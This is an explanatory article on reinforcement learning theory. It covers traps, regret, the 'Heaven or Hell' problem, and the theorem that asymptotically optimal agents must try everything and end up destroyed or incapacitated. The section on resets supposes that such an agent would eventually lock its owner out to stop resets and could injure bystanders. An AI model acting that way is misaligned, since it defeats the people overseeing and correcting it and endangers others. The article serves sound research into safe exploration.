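# Whether learning agents can lose the ability to act effectively as a side effect of learning

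## What a learning agent is, and how it can lose the ability to act

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, observes what follows, receives a numerical score for the result, and adjusts what it does next. Engineers train robots, game-playing programs and chatbots this way. The method works only if the agent sometimes tries actions whose effects it has not yet learned. A bad try usually does little harm, because the agent receives a low score and does something else next time.

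Some of the actions an agent tries while learning do lasting damage. A robot that rolls off a ledge to find out what is below gets a low score and can never act again. Less obviously, an agent can reach a false conclusion that keeps it from ever using a good option again, or training can degrade the neural network that computes its actions. In each case, the agent's own learning leaves it less able to act than before.

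### The learning loop

Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a robot that collects empty cans. At each step it can search for a can, wait for someone to bring it one, or go back to its base and recharge. Its observation is its battery level, high or low, and its reward is the number of cans it collects. The environment is whatever responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. Here it includes the building, the people and the robot's own battery. The history is the full record of actions, observations and rewards so far. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), most reinforcement learning algorithms repeat this cycle of observing, acting and collecting a reward.

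A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick its next action given the history. An example is "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low."

A robot rewarded only for collecting cans still has a reason to recharge, because a charged robot can go on collecting. The agent maximises value, which is the expected future reward of following a policy from a given history, with later rewards discounted. Discounting multiplies a reward by some factor γ (between 0 and 1) for every step of delay, so the value is the expected sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … With γ = 0.99, as Murphy (2024) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The factor also determines how far ahead the agent effectively looks, which is roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. If each step lasts a tenth of a second and γ is 0.95, that is two seconds, and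 a disaster much further off barely affects the value.

Exploration is taking an action to learn its effects rather than because it currently looks best. A can-collecting robot that has only ever searched for cans has no data on waiting for people to bring them. It might spend an afternoon waiting to see how many it gets. It might lose a few cans that way, or find that searching was a waste of battery.

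### Traps, resets and regret

If the can-collecting robot runs out of power during a search, it is stuck until someone rescues it. If there is no one to rescue it, the robot is in a trap, a situation that the agent cannot leave and in which it can no longer attain the reward it once could.

An irreversible step is a problem only if it leads to a worse state. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, which is irreversible but which nobody minds. It also treats irreversibility as relative to the agent's abilities. For example, a dropped glass stays broken for someone who has only glue.

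An environment without traps of this kind is ergodic, meaning that the agent can reach every state from every other and so can undo any mistake. (Some authors call this property "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stronger condition that every state remains reachable whatever policy the agent follows.) In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) observe that almost all proposed exploration methods assume ergodicity, and that authors present this assumption as a harmless technicality even though it rarely holds in problems of practical interest. Their example is a robot helicopter, which cannot recover by itself after a crash.

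An action that only sometimes leads to a trap can still disable an agent that keeps repeating it. Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2026), in *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning*, describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 point per time step. The safe route takes 20 steps, so it earns 80 points. The direct route takes 10 steps but leads through a crowd, where on each trip there is a 1% chance that someone destroys the robot. The direct route earns more on an average single trip, about 89 points. But a robot that always takes it has only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 trips and about a 5% chance of surviving 300, and once destroyed it earns nothing more.

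Discounting can make this worse. Suppose each trip is one step and the robot knows the odds exactly. If it weights each trip at less than about 92% of the one before, the direct route has the higher value, so the best policy under the robot's own objective is the one that gets it destroyed.

Most training avoids all this with a reset, in which something outside the agent puts the environment back into a starting state and the agent tries again. A robot learning to close a door needs someone to open it between attempts. Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, put the usual interval between resets at 100 to 1,000 steps, or a few seconds to a few minutes of operation, repeated over thousands or millions of trials. The "game over" state that ends such a trial is formally as bad as any trap, because it leads only to itself and gives a reward of 0, and only the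 reset makes it harmless.

Sharma and colleagues built a set of simulated robot tasks in which resets were rare, and ran existing algorithms on them. Standard methods and methods designed for learning without resets both struggled, often getting stuck in some part of the environment. The tasks were fairly simple simulations, so the results don't establish how a deployed robot would fare. But they suggest that good results under frequent resets are weak evidence of how well an algorithm learns without them.

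Regret is the reward a learning agent loses compared with a reference policy that starts from the same point. An agent that loses about one unit of reward on each of its first 100 steps and then acts perfectly has a regret that stays at about 100, so its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. An agent in a trap keeps losing reward at every step, so its regret grows in proportion to time, which is called linear regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once reached, forces regret to grow at least linearly.

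### Heaven or Hell

Kosoy gives an example with only two actions to show why traps are so hard to deal with. As long as the agent takes action *a*, it receives a reward of 1 at every step. If it ever takes action *b*, it enters a state where the reward is 0 forever, whatever it does. A second environment is identical except that *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that knows which environment it is in can always choose the safe action, but an agent that doesn't know can only find out by taking an action that might trap it.

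The agent has no history at the first step, so any learning rule must pick *a* with the same probability, *p*, in both environments. Where *b* is the fatal action, the agent enters the trap immediately with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected regret over *T* steps is at least (1 − *p*)*T*. In the swapped environment, its expected regret is at least *pT*. These bounds add up to *T*, so at least one of them is *T*/2 or more. Over 1,000 steps, the agent therefore loses at least 500 points on average in at least one of the two environments. It can flip a coin and lose half the points in each on average, or always pick *a* and lose none in one and all in the other.

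Being cleverer or having more general knowledge doesn't help the agent. *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes* (Osband and Van Roy, 2016) gives the same bound of *T*/2 for an agent that knows the entire structure of the problem except which action is which. The agent can make the one observation that would tell it this only after it has chosen.

A third action that pays ½ and changes nothing would let the agent avoid both *a* and *b*, but its worst-case regret would be no better than that of the coin flip. If the agent always takes this action, it never loses everything, but it loses ½ per step in both environments, which is *T*/2 again. If it waits for a while and then tries *a* or *b*, its regrets in the two environments still add up to at least *T*, so at least one of them is *T*/2 or more.

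*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither ignore it nor risk trying it. To decide, the agent needs something from outside its own experience: a guarantee that mistakes are recoverable, prior knowledge of what is dangerous, or help from someone who knows.

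We can also define the problem away by judging an agent only on whether it does as well as possible *from wherever it has ended up*. An agent in Hell meets this standard, because all actions there are equally useless. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, remark that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally". They also prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, an agent guaranteed to meet even this forgiving standard in every computable environment ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

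### Three ways to lose the ability to act

Traps are the most studied way for a learning agent to lose its ability to act, but not the only one. Murphy distinguishes three things that change while a learning agent runs: the state of the environment, the agent's internal state (its beliefs about the environment), and the parameters of its policy, which in modern systems are the weights of a neural network. Any of these can go wrong, and the chances of repair depend on which one does.

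An agent's actions can stop having useful effects on the world. Sharma and colleagues mention a robot arm that pushes an object out of its own reach. The arm and its software still work, but no sequence of movements will bring the object back. Destruction of the agent also counts as this kind of loss. Cohen and colleagues suggest it could mean that all future rewards are 0, or that future observations and rewards no longer depend on what the agent does. By definition, the agent cannot reverse such a loss. People often can, by putting the object back on the table or carrying the robot to its charger. Sometimes nobody can, and Kosoy gives controlling a spaceship and performing surgery as examples of tasks where this matters.

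Other agents *could* act well, but their beliefs or incentives keep them from trying. Suppose the agent in the three-action example starts out convinced that *a* and *b* both lead to Hell. It then takes its ½ per step forever. If the conviction is false, the agent never finds out, because it would have to try *a* or *b* to learn otherwise. For any computable policy, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) constructs starting beliefs that make an idealised agent follow that policy for fear of Hell. The agent deviates only if it already expects very little reward from continuing. Rewards that punish errors and give nothing for useful work can have a similar effect.

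In principle this loss is reversible. Nothing in the world is broken, and someone else could supply the missing evidence, change the rewards, or make the agent take the avoided action once. (Whether to do so is another matter. In Heaven or Hell the fearful agent may be right, and Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable for an agent to stop exploring when the risk outweighs the likely gain.)

Finally, the network that computes the agent's actions can degrade. The environment still responds and the rewards still make sense, but the network produces worse actions from histories than it used to, or it has become slow to learn from new data, a problem researchers call loss of plasticity. More training of the same kind may not help. The people running the training can usually undo the damage by reloading an earlier copy of the network or starting again from fresh weights, but they lose whatever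 the network has learned since.

The last two are hard to tell apart in practice, because a trained network stores its habits of inaction in the same weights that can degrade. One rough test is to change the rewards or the data and continue training. If useful behaviour returns at the normal speed, the incentives were probably the cause. If the network learns hardly anything new, the problem is more likely in the network.

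### What counts as a side effect of learning

A loss of ability is a side effect of learning if it was caused by something the agent did in order to learn, by what it learned, or by the training updates. This excludes damage that would have happened anyway, such as a lightning strike, and people switching the agent off, even for good reason. It also excludes lack of skill. A chess program that loses a game has not lost any ability, since it can play the next game just as well.

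A loss can count as a side effect of learning even when something outside the agent does the damage. If someone in the crowd smashes the delivery robot, the loss counts if the robot was there because training on per-trip scores had taught it to take the direct route.

A learning helicopter that crashes on its first flight is a harder case because it was certainly unskilled, but lack of skill alone doesn't explain the crash. Moldovan and Abbeel describe how a human novice learns to fly one. The novice repeatedly spins the blades up until the helicopter barely lifts off, then puts it straight back down, and tries the other controls only while low enough to land safely if the power is cut. The novice starts with no more knowledge of flying than the program but explores more cautiously.

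## Why an agent that can learn any environment must eventually try everything

A novice helicopter pilot loses nothing by not trying full power in the first lesson, because the pilot has only one machine to learn and already knows that falling from a height does damage. An agent that must cope with any environment cannot rely on such knowledge, because it is false in some environments.

Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent is certain to end up acting optimally in every computable environment, it must keep trying every behaviour open to it, including those that have gone badly every time so far. If one of these behaviours can destroy the agent, it eventually will, unless the agent first loses the opportunity to try it. The theorem concerns idealised agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody has built.

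### What the guarantee demands

An environment is computable if a program can compute the probability of each observation and reward to any desired precision, given the history and the latest action. Computable environments include ones with traps, ones whose rules change over time, and ones that never return to an earlier state. In one example from Cohen and colleagues, the agent gets a reward only when it correctly says whether the number of the current time step is prime or composite.

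Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and the value is rescaled to the same range. With a constant discount factor γ, the rescaled value is the discounted sum of future rewards multiplied by 1 − γ. A value of 1 means full reward at every future step, and a value of 0 means none.

Let Vₜ be the value of the agent's policy from the history it has at step t. Let Bₜ be the best value that any policy could attain from that same history. The gap dₜ = Bₜ − Vₜ is what the agent still loses by not knowing its environment. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two versions of asymptotic optimality with it:

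- **Strong asymptotic optimality:** in every environment of the class, dₜ → 0 with probability 1.
- **Weak asymptotic optimality:** in every environment of the class, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₜ)/t → 0 with probability 1.

Lattimore and Hutter worked with environments that involve no chance. Cohen and colleagues take over the definitions for all computable environments, random ones included.

A two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, illustrates the difference between strong and weak optimality. Lever 1 pays 1 with probability 2/3 and lever 0 pays 1 with probability 1/3; otherwise they pay nothing. The best policy always pulls lever 1 and has a value of 2/3. A strongly optimal agent's probability of pulling lever 1 must tend to 1, while a weakly optimal agent only needs the *fraction* of steps on which it pulls lever 1 to tend to 1.

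Suppose an agent pulls lever 0, the worse lever, at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and lever 1 at all other steps. By step 1,024 it has pulled the worse lever 11 times, or on about 1% of steps, and this percentage keeps shrinking. The agent meets the weak standard on this bandit but fails the strong one, because at every step whose number is a power of 2, pulling the worse lever loses it at least (1 − γ)/3 in value, however many steps it has taken.

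A strongly optimal agent can also explore forever if it does so at random. If it pulls lever 0 with probability 1/t at step t, the probability tends to 0, and so does the gap. But the sum of these probabilities, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, so the agent pulls lever 0 infinitely many times.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic agent can be strongly optimal. If such an agent starts a long exploration that yields no reward, its value drops as soon as it starts, so it must eventually stop making long explorations. But then it misses any reward that requires one.

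They also prove that no deterministic program is even weakly optimal. For any such program, someone could write an environment that runs a copy of it to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent would receive no reward, though it could have received 1 at every step by choosing any other action. This is why the agents that do meet the standard are mathematical objects rather than software.

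### Why an agent in a trap passes the test

Bₜ is the best value the agent can attain from its current situation, even if it could have attained more at the start. An agent that has taken the fatal action in Heaven or Hell therefore has a gap of 0 at every later step and passes even the strong test.

Lattimore and Hutter point this out themselves, and think it is probably unavoidable for any learning algorithm in an environment that is not ergodic.

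Despite this flaw, asymptotic optimality is hard to replace. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, examines the alternatives and finds each either unattainable or close to empty. An agent can't keep its regret low in every environment, as Heaven or Hell shows. Maximising expected reward under one's beliefs is attainable, but almost any policy does this if the starting beliefs are odd enough. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, and every policy meets this requirement once the class contains all computable environments. Leike is not enthusiastic about asymptotic optimality either, since it ignores any finite number of steps, and an agent could waste its first million without penalty.

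*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) shows that if an agent can always win back most of what it has lost, and the discounting is reasonably well behaved, then an agent whose expected gap from optimal tends to 0 also has an average regret per step that tends to 0. So the leniency of asymptotic optimality matters only in environments with something like a trap.

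A cautious agent that avoids everything suspicious can fail even this lenient test, however well it does with what remains. The test covers every computable environment, and in some of them the suspicious option is the best one.

### How the known agents explore

Cohen and colleagues single out three agents with guarantees of this kind. All three are Bayesian, meaning that they start with a probability for each computable environment and revise the probabilities after every observation. They differ in when they depart from the action that looks best on average.

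**Thompson sampling** draws one environment at random, according to the current probabilities, and acts as though it were the true one. It draws again after one effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards carry almost no weight. If that means less than 1% of the total weight, the horizon is 459 steps when γ = 0.99. If the drawn environment wrongly predicts high rewards, the agent discovers the error by following the best policy for that environment. The true environment's probability never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it.

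Leike and colleagues prove that this agent's expected gap tends to 0 but that the agent is not strongly optimal. In their counterexample, a two-step detour usually leads nowhere. Occasionally the agent draws an environment in which the detour is worthwhile, and takes the first step. It would then do best to turn back, but it has committed to the detour and continues. With γ = 0.9, it loses at least 0.045 in value each time, and this happens infinitely often.

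**BayesExp** explores to gain information. Before each decision, it calculates how much its beliefs would be expected to change if it followed the most informative policy for one effective horizon. If the expected change is above a threshold, it explores for the whole horizon. Otherwise, it takes the action that looks best. The threshold falls over time, but explorations still become rarer because the agent's initial uncertainty is finite, which limits how much it can learn. Leike's condition for weak optimality is that the effective horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. Otherwise, each exploration takes up a fixed share of the agent's life so far, and the average gap never disappears.

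**Inq**, short for Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, was the first agent proved to be strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) let it consider "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to be as informative as possible. Inq takes the next step of a given expedition with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. For an expedition of m steps, this probability is at most 1/(m²(m + 1)) at each step. For three steps the limit is 1 in 36, so the agent completes a given three-step expedition at most about once in 47,000 attempts. Because Inq never commits to finishing an expedition, it avoids the problem that Thompson sampling has, where an agent locked into long expeditions would lose value every time it began one. The proof requires that the agent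 does not become ever more farsighted.

Taking a random action with probability 1/t at step t is enough exploration for the bandit, but not for every environment. Suppose a lever works only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. The probabilities 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … add up to 1, so the agent will explore at one of these steps only once on average in its entire life, and there is a 29% chance that it never does. An agent whose exploration declined more slowly would find this lever, but Cohen and colleagues note that there are always rarer events that it would miss. Agents that explore according to what they still have to learn do not depend on a fixed schedule.

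### The "try everything" lemma

Leike had already recognized that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure. In his thesis, he states the dilemma in a sentence suggested by the philosopher Toby Ord: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

The lemma that Cohen and colleagues prove makes this precise. It needs two notions:

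- A **context** is a kind of situation that a program can recognise from the history, such as "the battery is below 10%" or "the robot is at the edge of the loading dock".
- A **behaviour**, for this purpose, is any computable deterministic policy followed for some fixed number of steps, such as "drive forwards for three steps".

The lemma states that if a context recurs forever, a strongly optimal agent will, with probability 1, carry out any given behaviour from that context infinitely often.

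The proof uses an assumption called No Heaven, which the next section examines. Under this assumption, the agent's value in the true environment eventually stays below some number less than 1, so the agent is not heading for near-perfect reward forever.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 0.6 per step by collecting cans. A lever on the wall is always within reach, but every pull so far has given a reward of 0. The argument for pulling it once more is as follows.

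1. Suppose that the robot pulls the lever exactly seven times and then never again.
2. Construct an impostor environment. It is identical to the true one until the eighth pull. The eighth pull pays 1, and so does every step after it, whatever the robot does. This environment is computable, because a program can produce it by running the true environment and counting pulls.
3. The robot never makes the eighth pull. So it has the same history in both environments, and nothing it observes could ever tell it which of the two it is in.
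4. In the impostor environment, the best attainable value after the seventh pull is 1, since one more pull would secure full reward forever. The robot's own value is 0.6. The gap is 0.4, and it stays there.
5. But the robot is supposed to be strongly optimal in *every* computable environment, and the impostor is one of them. So the supposition was false, and the robot doesn't stop at seven.

The same argument applies to any number of pulls, not just seven. The probability that the robot stops after any given number is 0, so the probability that it ever stops is also 0.

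The argument needs No Heaven because, if the robot already earned 1 at every step, the impostor could not give a higher reward. The gap would then be 0, and the robot could leave the lever alone.

The argument also applies to an agent that always keeps some chance of pulling the lever but lets that chance shrink. Either the chances are large enough that it is certain to pull again, which is the lemma's conclusion, or there are runs in which it has pulled for the last time. In those runs, the chance of any later pull approaches zero and the agent's value in the impostor environment settles at 0.6, which leads to the same contradiction as before.

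The argument extends to longer behaviours, such as three pulls in a row, one step at a time. We already know that the robot keeps making single pulls forever, so it will keep finding itself having just pulled once. Suppose it eventually stopped making double pulls. We could then construct an impostor that opens the gates of Heaven on the next double pull after the robot's last one. From then on, each time the robot had just pulled once, it would be one action away from a value of 1. Because it would never take that action, the gap would keep reappearing. The robot must therefore keep making double pulls forever, and the same reasoning extends to three pulls in a row and to any longer run.

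The guarantee covers unlikely environments too, so it applies to the impostor even if the agent has excellent evidence that the lever is useless and gives the impostor a probability of one in a billion.

Cohen and colleagues report that one of them wondered as a child whether jumping from a great enough height would let him fly. A strongly optimal agent in his position would have jumped to find out. He thought it very unlikely that he would fly and did not test it, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question and might be missing out on something enormous.

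### From trying everything to being destroyed

To get from the lemma to the theorem, we need to define what it means for an agent to be *able* to bring about an event. Cohen and colleagues define an event as a set of complete, infinite histories. For example, the event "the agent gets destroyed" is the set of all histories in which the agent is destroyed at some point.

An event is **accessible infinitely often** if there are a context, a computable deterministic policy, a number of steps k and a probability ε > 0 such that:

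- the context recurs infinitely often, and
- whenever the agent is in that context, following the policy for k steps brings the event about with a probability greater than ε.

If no such combination exists, the event **becomes inaccessible**. An agent is **incapacitated** if its own destruction has become inaccessible.

**Theorem 1.** If the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event happens or becomes inaccessible.

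If the event has become inaccessible, there is nothing to prove. If it is accessible infinitely often, the lemma applies to the policy and context in the definition, so the agent follows that policy for k steps from that context infinitely often. Infinitely many of these attempts do not overlap. Each of these fails to produce the event with probability at most 1 − ε, so the probability that N of them all fail is at most (1 − ε)ᴺ. This tends to 0 as N grows, so the event happens with probability 1.

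The theorem implies that the agent either tries something that destroys it or ends up in a situation where it no longer has a recurring, recognisable chance to destroy itself.

The second fate is called "incapacitated", though it sounds like safety, because a person or an autopilot that could not destroy itself would have lost nearly all its normal abilities. An autopilot that can steer, for example, can steer into a mountain. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a pen, which is enough to give a person the means of self-destruction, as mental hospitals are aware. They concede that the word would be wrong for a chess program, which cannot destroy itself and is none the worse for it.

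The definition is slightly broader than this reading of it. Suppose a danger recurs forever, but the chance of dying from it halves each time. Then no fixed ε works, so destruction counts as inaccessible, even though the agent still runs some risk each time and has not obviously lost any useful ability. Under the theorem, this agent would count as incapacitated, though most people would say its world had become safer.

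The paper deliberately leaves "destruction" undefined. It suggests two readings, rewards of 0 forever or actions that have no effect, but neither quite matches the ordinary idea. For instance, an agent might copy itself to another machine before the original goes dead. For readers who doubt that the ordinary idea can be formalised, the paper suggests using the set of histories that you, sitting at a terminal, would be more than 90% likely to label as the destruction of the agent. Your answers depend on the wiring of your brain, which has a formal description in principle, and the theorem requires only a description of that kind.

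The proof doesn't depend on the action being destructive. The theorem applies equally to the robot throwing its cans down a lift shaft, calling the fire brigade, or arranging the cans in alphabetical order. The robot will eventually do any of these things that it keeps having a real chance to do.

Researchers had long known that agents designed for low regret in ergodic environments fall into traps in environments that contain them. Cohen and colleagues regard their result as more substantial because asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, yet still ruins the agent.

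### What changes under weak optimality

A weakly optimal agent may neglect opportunities that come up rarely enough, because they hardly affect the average gap. The corresponding theorem therefore covers only contexts that occur **regularly**, meaning that the fraction of steps on which they occur stays above some positive number in the long run. For example, the robot passes a ledge regularly if it does so at every tenth step, but not if it does so only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, even though it would still pass the ledge infinitely often.

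**Theorem 2.** If the true environment satisfies No Heaven and the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal, then for any event, with probability 1, the event happens or stops being regularly accessible.

For events that a single action can bring about, the proof works as before. If the robot stops pulling a lever that is always within reach, the gap in the impostor environment is 0.4 at every later step, so the average gap tends to 0.4 rather than 0.

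For longer behaviours, Cohen and colleagues' proof has a gap. They show that the agent can't be one action away from the impostor's Heaven on a positive fraction of steps. They then assume that this happens only finitely often, which they need to extend the argument from one pull to two. That stronger claim follows from strong optimality but not from weak optimality.

The hole matters when the behaviour is long compared with how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose that the robot gets a reward of ½ per step, that γ = 0.6, and that pulling the lever gives 0. An impostor opens Heaven on the third pull in a row. Starting a run of three pulls is worth 0.6² = 0.36, less than the ½ the robot already gets, so even in the impostor environment it is right not to start. Stopping is a mistake only when the robot has already pulled once or twice in a row, and it can make those moments too rare to count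 against weak optimality. So a weakly optimal agent could avoid pulling three times in a row forever, and it would survive if that were the only thing that could destroy it.

Theorem 2 is therefore too broad as stated, but the argument can be repaired for sufficiently short behaviours. Heaven at the end of m actions is worth at least γ^(m − 1) at the outset, and the contradiction follows whenever this exceeds the value the agent already has. For an agent that earns ½ per step with γ = 0.99, the repaired argument covers behaviours of up to 69 actions. Cohen and colleagues also state that all three known agents try everything whether or not there is a Heaven.

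Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Leike and colleagues prove only that its expected gap tends to 0. They leave weak optimality as an open question, since neither property implies the other. This makes little difference to Theorem 2, because if the robot has, with some positive probability, a gap of 0.4 on a positive fraction of all steps, then its expected gap can't tend to 0 either. So the result that Leike and colleagues did prove is enough for the repaired argument to apply to Thompson sampling.

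### How long the agent survives

Suppose each try carries a 1% chance of destroying the agent, like the delivery robot's trips through the crowd. The agent then has the same 37% chance of surviving 100 tries, and about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000. The delivery robot kept taking the risk because each trip looked profitable, but an asymptotically optimal agent keeps taking it even when every try so far has gained it nothing.

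The theorem does not specify how long this takes, and it can take extremely long. If the agent tries the dangerous action with probability 1/t at step t, starting from step 2, it will try it only about 13 times on average in its first million steps, and has an 87% chance of surviving them. Its chance of survival would fall to 10% only after about 10¹⁰⁰ steps. "With probability 1" describes what happens over infinite time, so an agent that runs for ten years might never be affected.

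The picture is different if a single try is fatal. Imagine a world with one trap, which the agent can enter at any step by taking one particular action. Compare an agent that explores this action with probability 1/t at step t with an agent that explores it with probability 1/t², both starting from step 2. Their chances of surviving through step T are

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/3) … (1 − 1/T) = 1/T

and

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/T²) = (T + 1)/(2T).

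| Survival through step | Exploring with probability 1/t | Exploring with probability 1/t² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 50.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| in the limit | 0 | 50% |

The agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t is certain to fall into the trap eventually. The agent that explores with probability 1/t² has a 50% chance of never falling in, and almost all of its risk comes in the first few steps. If it avoids the trap for the first ten steps, that chance rises to about 91%.

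The 1/t² agent gives up both strong and weak asymptotic optimality. In a world that looks the same until the agent takes the untried action, but where that action leads to Heaven, the agent has the same even chance of never taking it. If it otherwise earns ½ per step, then in half of all runs its gap stays at ½ forever, so its average gap doesn't tend to 0 either.

Lattimore and Hutter observe that once an agent has stopped exploring, the environment can also change without the agent finding out. Suppose the action is harmless and useless for the first 999 steps, but leads to Heaven from step 1,000 onwards. The probability that the 1/t² agent tries it again after the change is about 1 in 1,000. The 1/t agent is certain to find out, just as it would have been certain to find the trap. A Bayes-optimal agent may also decide to stop exploring, and an agent with a mentor can leave exploring to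 the mentor, who knows where the traps are, but neither is then guaranteed to learn every computable environment.

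## What the result assumes about the environment

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee of learning every computable environment. It may also not apply if the environment is more favorable than the theorem assumes. The proof by Cohen and colleagues assumes that the agent keeps getting chances to destroy itself, has no way to secure near-perfect reward forever, can rule out no computable environment, and is not rescued after a disaster. Any of these assumptions can fail, and the consequences are quite different depending on which one does. Even when they all hold, the theorem puts no limit on how long the disaster may take to happen.

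### When destruction is out of reach

Suppose the only dangerous place in the can-collecting robot's building is an open lift shaft, and the robot pushes a barrier across it. The robot's destruction is still accessible, because an event counts as accessible if a sequence of actions could bring it about, and the robot could move the barrier aside and drive forwards. A strongly optimal robot will eventually do so. Only a precaution that the robot can't reverse, such as filling the shaft with concrete, makes destruction permanently inaccessible.

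A robot that has filled the shaft is incapacitated under the definition, even though it collects cans as well as before. Cohen and colleagues defend the word "incapacitated" only for advanced agents such as people and autopilots, and their defence is stronger for agents that can do more. Someone who can walk, drive, cook and use tools has thousands of ways to die, and removing them all would be hard without also removing most of those abilities. The wheeled robot's only way to die is the lift shaft, and it can fill the shaft without losing any other ability.

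The definition also counts an agent as incapacitated if its risk halves at every encounter with a danger, though it has lost no ability. Such an agent may well survive, but the definition doesn't distinguish it from one that is doomed. For example, risks of 1%, 1/2%, 1/3%, 1/4% and so on also eventually fall below every fixed level ε, but their sum grows without limit, so an agent that keeps meeting the danger is certain to die of it.

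The verdict also depends on how destruction is defined. Cohen and colleagues concede that if it means "rewards of 0 forever", it could become inaccessible for "esoteric reasons" that have little to do with real incapacity. Suppose a faulty counter credits the robot with one can every midnight, whatever happens. Then the robot's rewards never stop for good, even if it is in pieces at the bottom of the shaft. Nothing can destroy it under this definition, so it counts as incapacitated from its first day.

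### When someone resets the agent

Regular resets have a similar effect. If the owner replaces the wrecked robot every morning and copies its history into the new one, no accident can end the agent's rewards forever.

The theorem still applies to the accidents. A strongly optimal robot will keep driving into the shaft, perhaps at longer and longer intervals, and the owner will keep paying for new robots. The theorem also applies to the robot ending the resets, say by locking the owner out of the building. If the robot keeps having a real chance to do that, it eventually will. So resets protect an agent only if it can't interfere with them, and they don't undo injuries to anyone standing at the bottom of the shaft.

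### When the agent is already in Heaven

The No Heaven assumption is that, in the true environment, the agent's value does not get arbitrarily close to 1 over time. The agent can still receive the maximum reward infinitely often. With γ = 0.99, for example, a robot that gets a reward of 0 on every tenth step and 1 on all others has a value of about 0.9, so the assumption holds. If the zeros come only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, the value gets arbitrarily close to 1 during the long gaps, and the assumption fails.

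The assumption would hold for most real machines, because small imperfections are enough to satisfy it. If a random fault deprives the robot of its reward on one step in a thousand, its value is at most 0.999. In the proof's impostor environment, one more try gives a reward of 1 on every step from then on, which is still better by 0.001. That gap is enough for the proof because it never closes, so the robot must keep risking the lift shaft.

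Designers could, however, make the assumption fail on purpose by giving the maximum reward for something the agent can reliably do. Suppose the robot gets the full reward of 1 at every step if it has collected at least ten cans in the past day. A robot that can reliably do this is already in Heaven, so the proof gives it no reason to try anything else. Cohen and colleagues consider a related case, in which people decide to give an agent near-maximal rewards forever and the agent can recognise this. The agent could then stop exploring, which they say would basically amount to freezing its policy.

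The agent would have to be built to stop, though, as Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq are not.

### When the agent knows some of the rules

Cohen and colleagues work with all computable environments because they want their result to cover advanced agents in the real world. They remark that if they had proved it only for a setting simpler than the real world, with a small set of fully visible states, one could expect the difficulty to go away as AI advances.

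An agent that can rule out some environments may be able to avoid trying some actions. The robot can avoid driving into the shaft only if it treats every environment in which driving in is beneficial as impossible, not just very unlikely.

Knowing a lot about the world doesn't necessarily help. Take the version of Heaven or Hell with a third action that always gives a reward of ½, and suppose the agent knows everything except which of *a* and *b* leads to Heaven and which to Hell. An asymptotically optimal agent can't take the third action forever, because it would fall short of the optimum by ½ in both possible environments. It has to try *a* or *b* at some point, and in at least one of the two environments it then has at least an even chance of choosing Hell.

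This bears on an objection that a commenter made under the forum post *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, which announced the paper. The commenter pointed out that people don't wander around looking for cash that someone might have left on the pavement, because they have general knowledge of how things work. The theorem concerns an agent that must do well even if the laws of physics change tomorrow. The commenter argued that we know they won't, so we can get optimal results without trying everything.

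One of the paper's authors replied that we are only *pretty sure* they won't, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still leave us to choose between forgoing some knowledge, and perhaps some good policies, and destroying ourselves. He gave the example of science. According to the "vulnerable world hypothesis", some possible discovery could make it very easy to devastate civilisation. Anyone who would slow down research in certain areas for that reason is choosing to forgo some knowledge for the sake of safety.

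The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can exclude enough environments. But the laws of physics exclude fewer environments than one might think. For example, a lever that looks useless could dispense a thousand cans on its eighth pull without breaking any physical law, since someone may have wired it that way. Similarly, a chemist can know all the relevant physics and still not know whether a new compound will explode.

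Another commenter mentioned toddlers, who would investigate electrical sockets, moving vehicles and poisonous plants if nobody protected them. Toddlers grow up to be very capable, but they rely on other people for much of the caution.

A commenter also objected that some exploration is safe once an agent has a good model of the world. The agent can explore where it is unsure how good the result will be but confident that it won't do permanent harm. For example, someone trying a new dish in a restaurant doesn't know whether they will like it but is almost certain it won't kill them. The author who had replied about physics did not dispute this.

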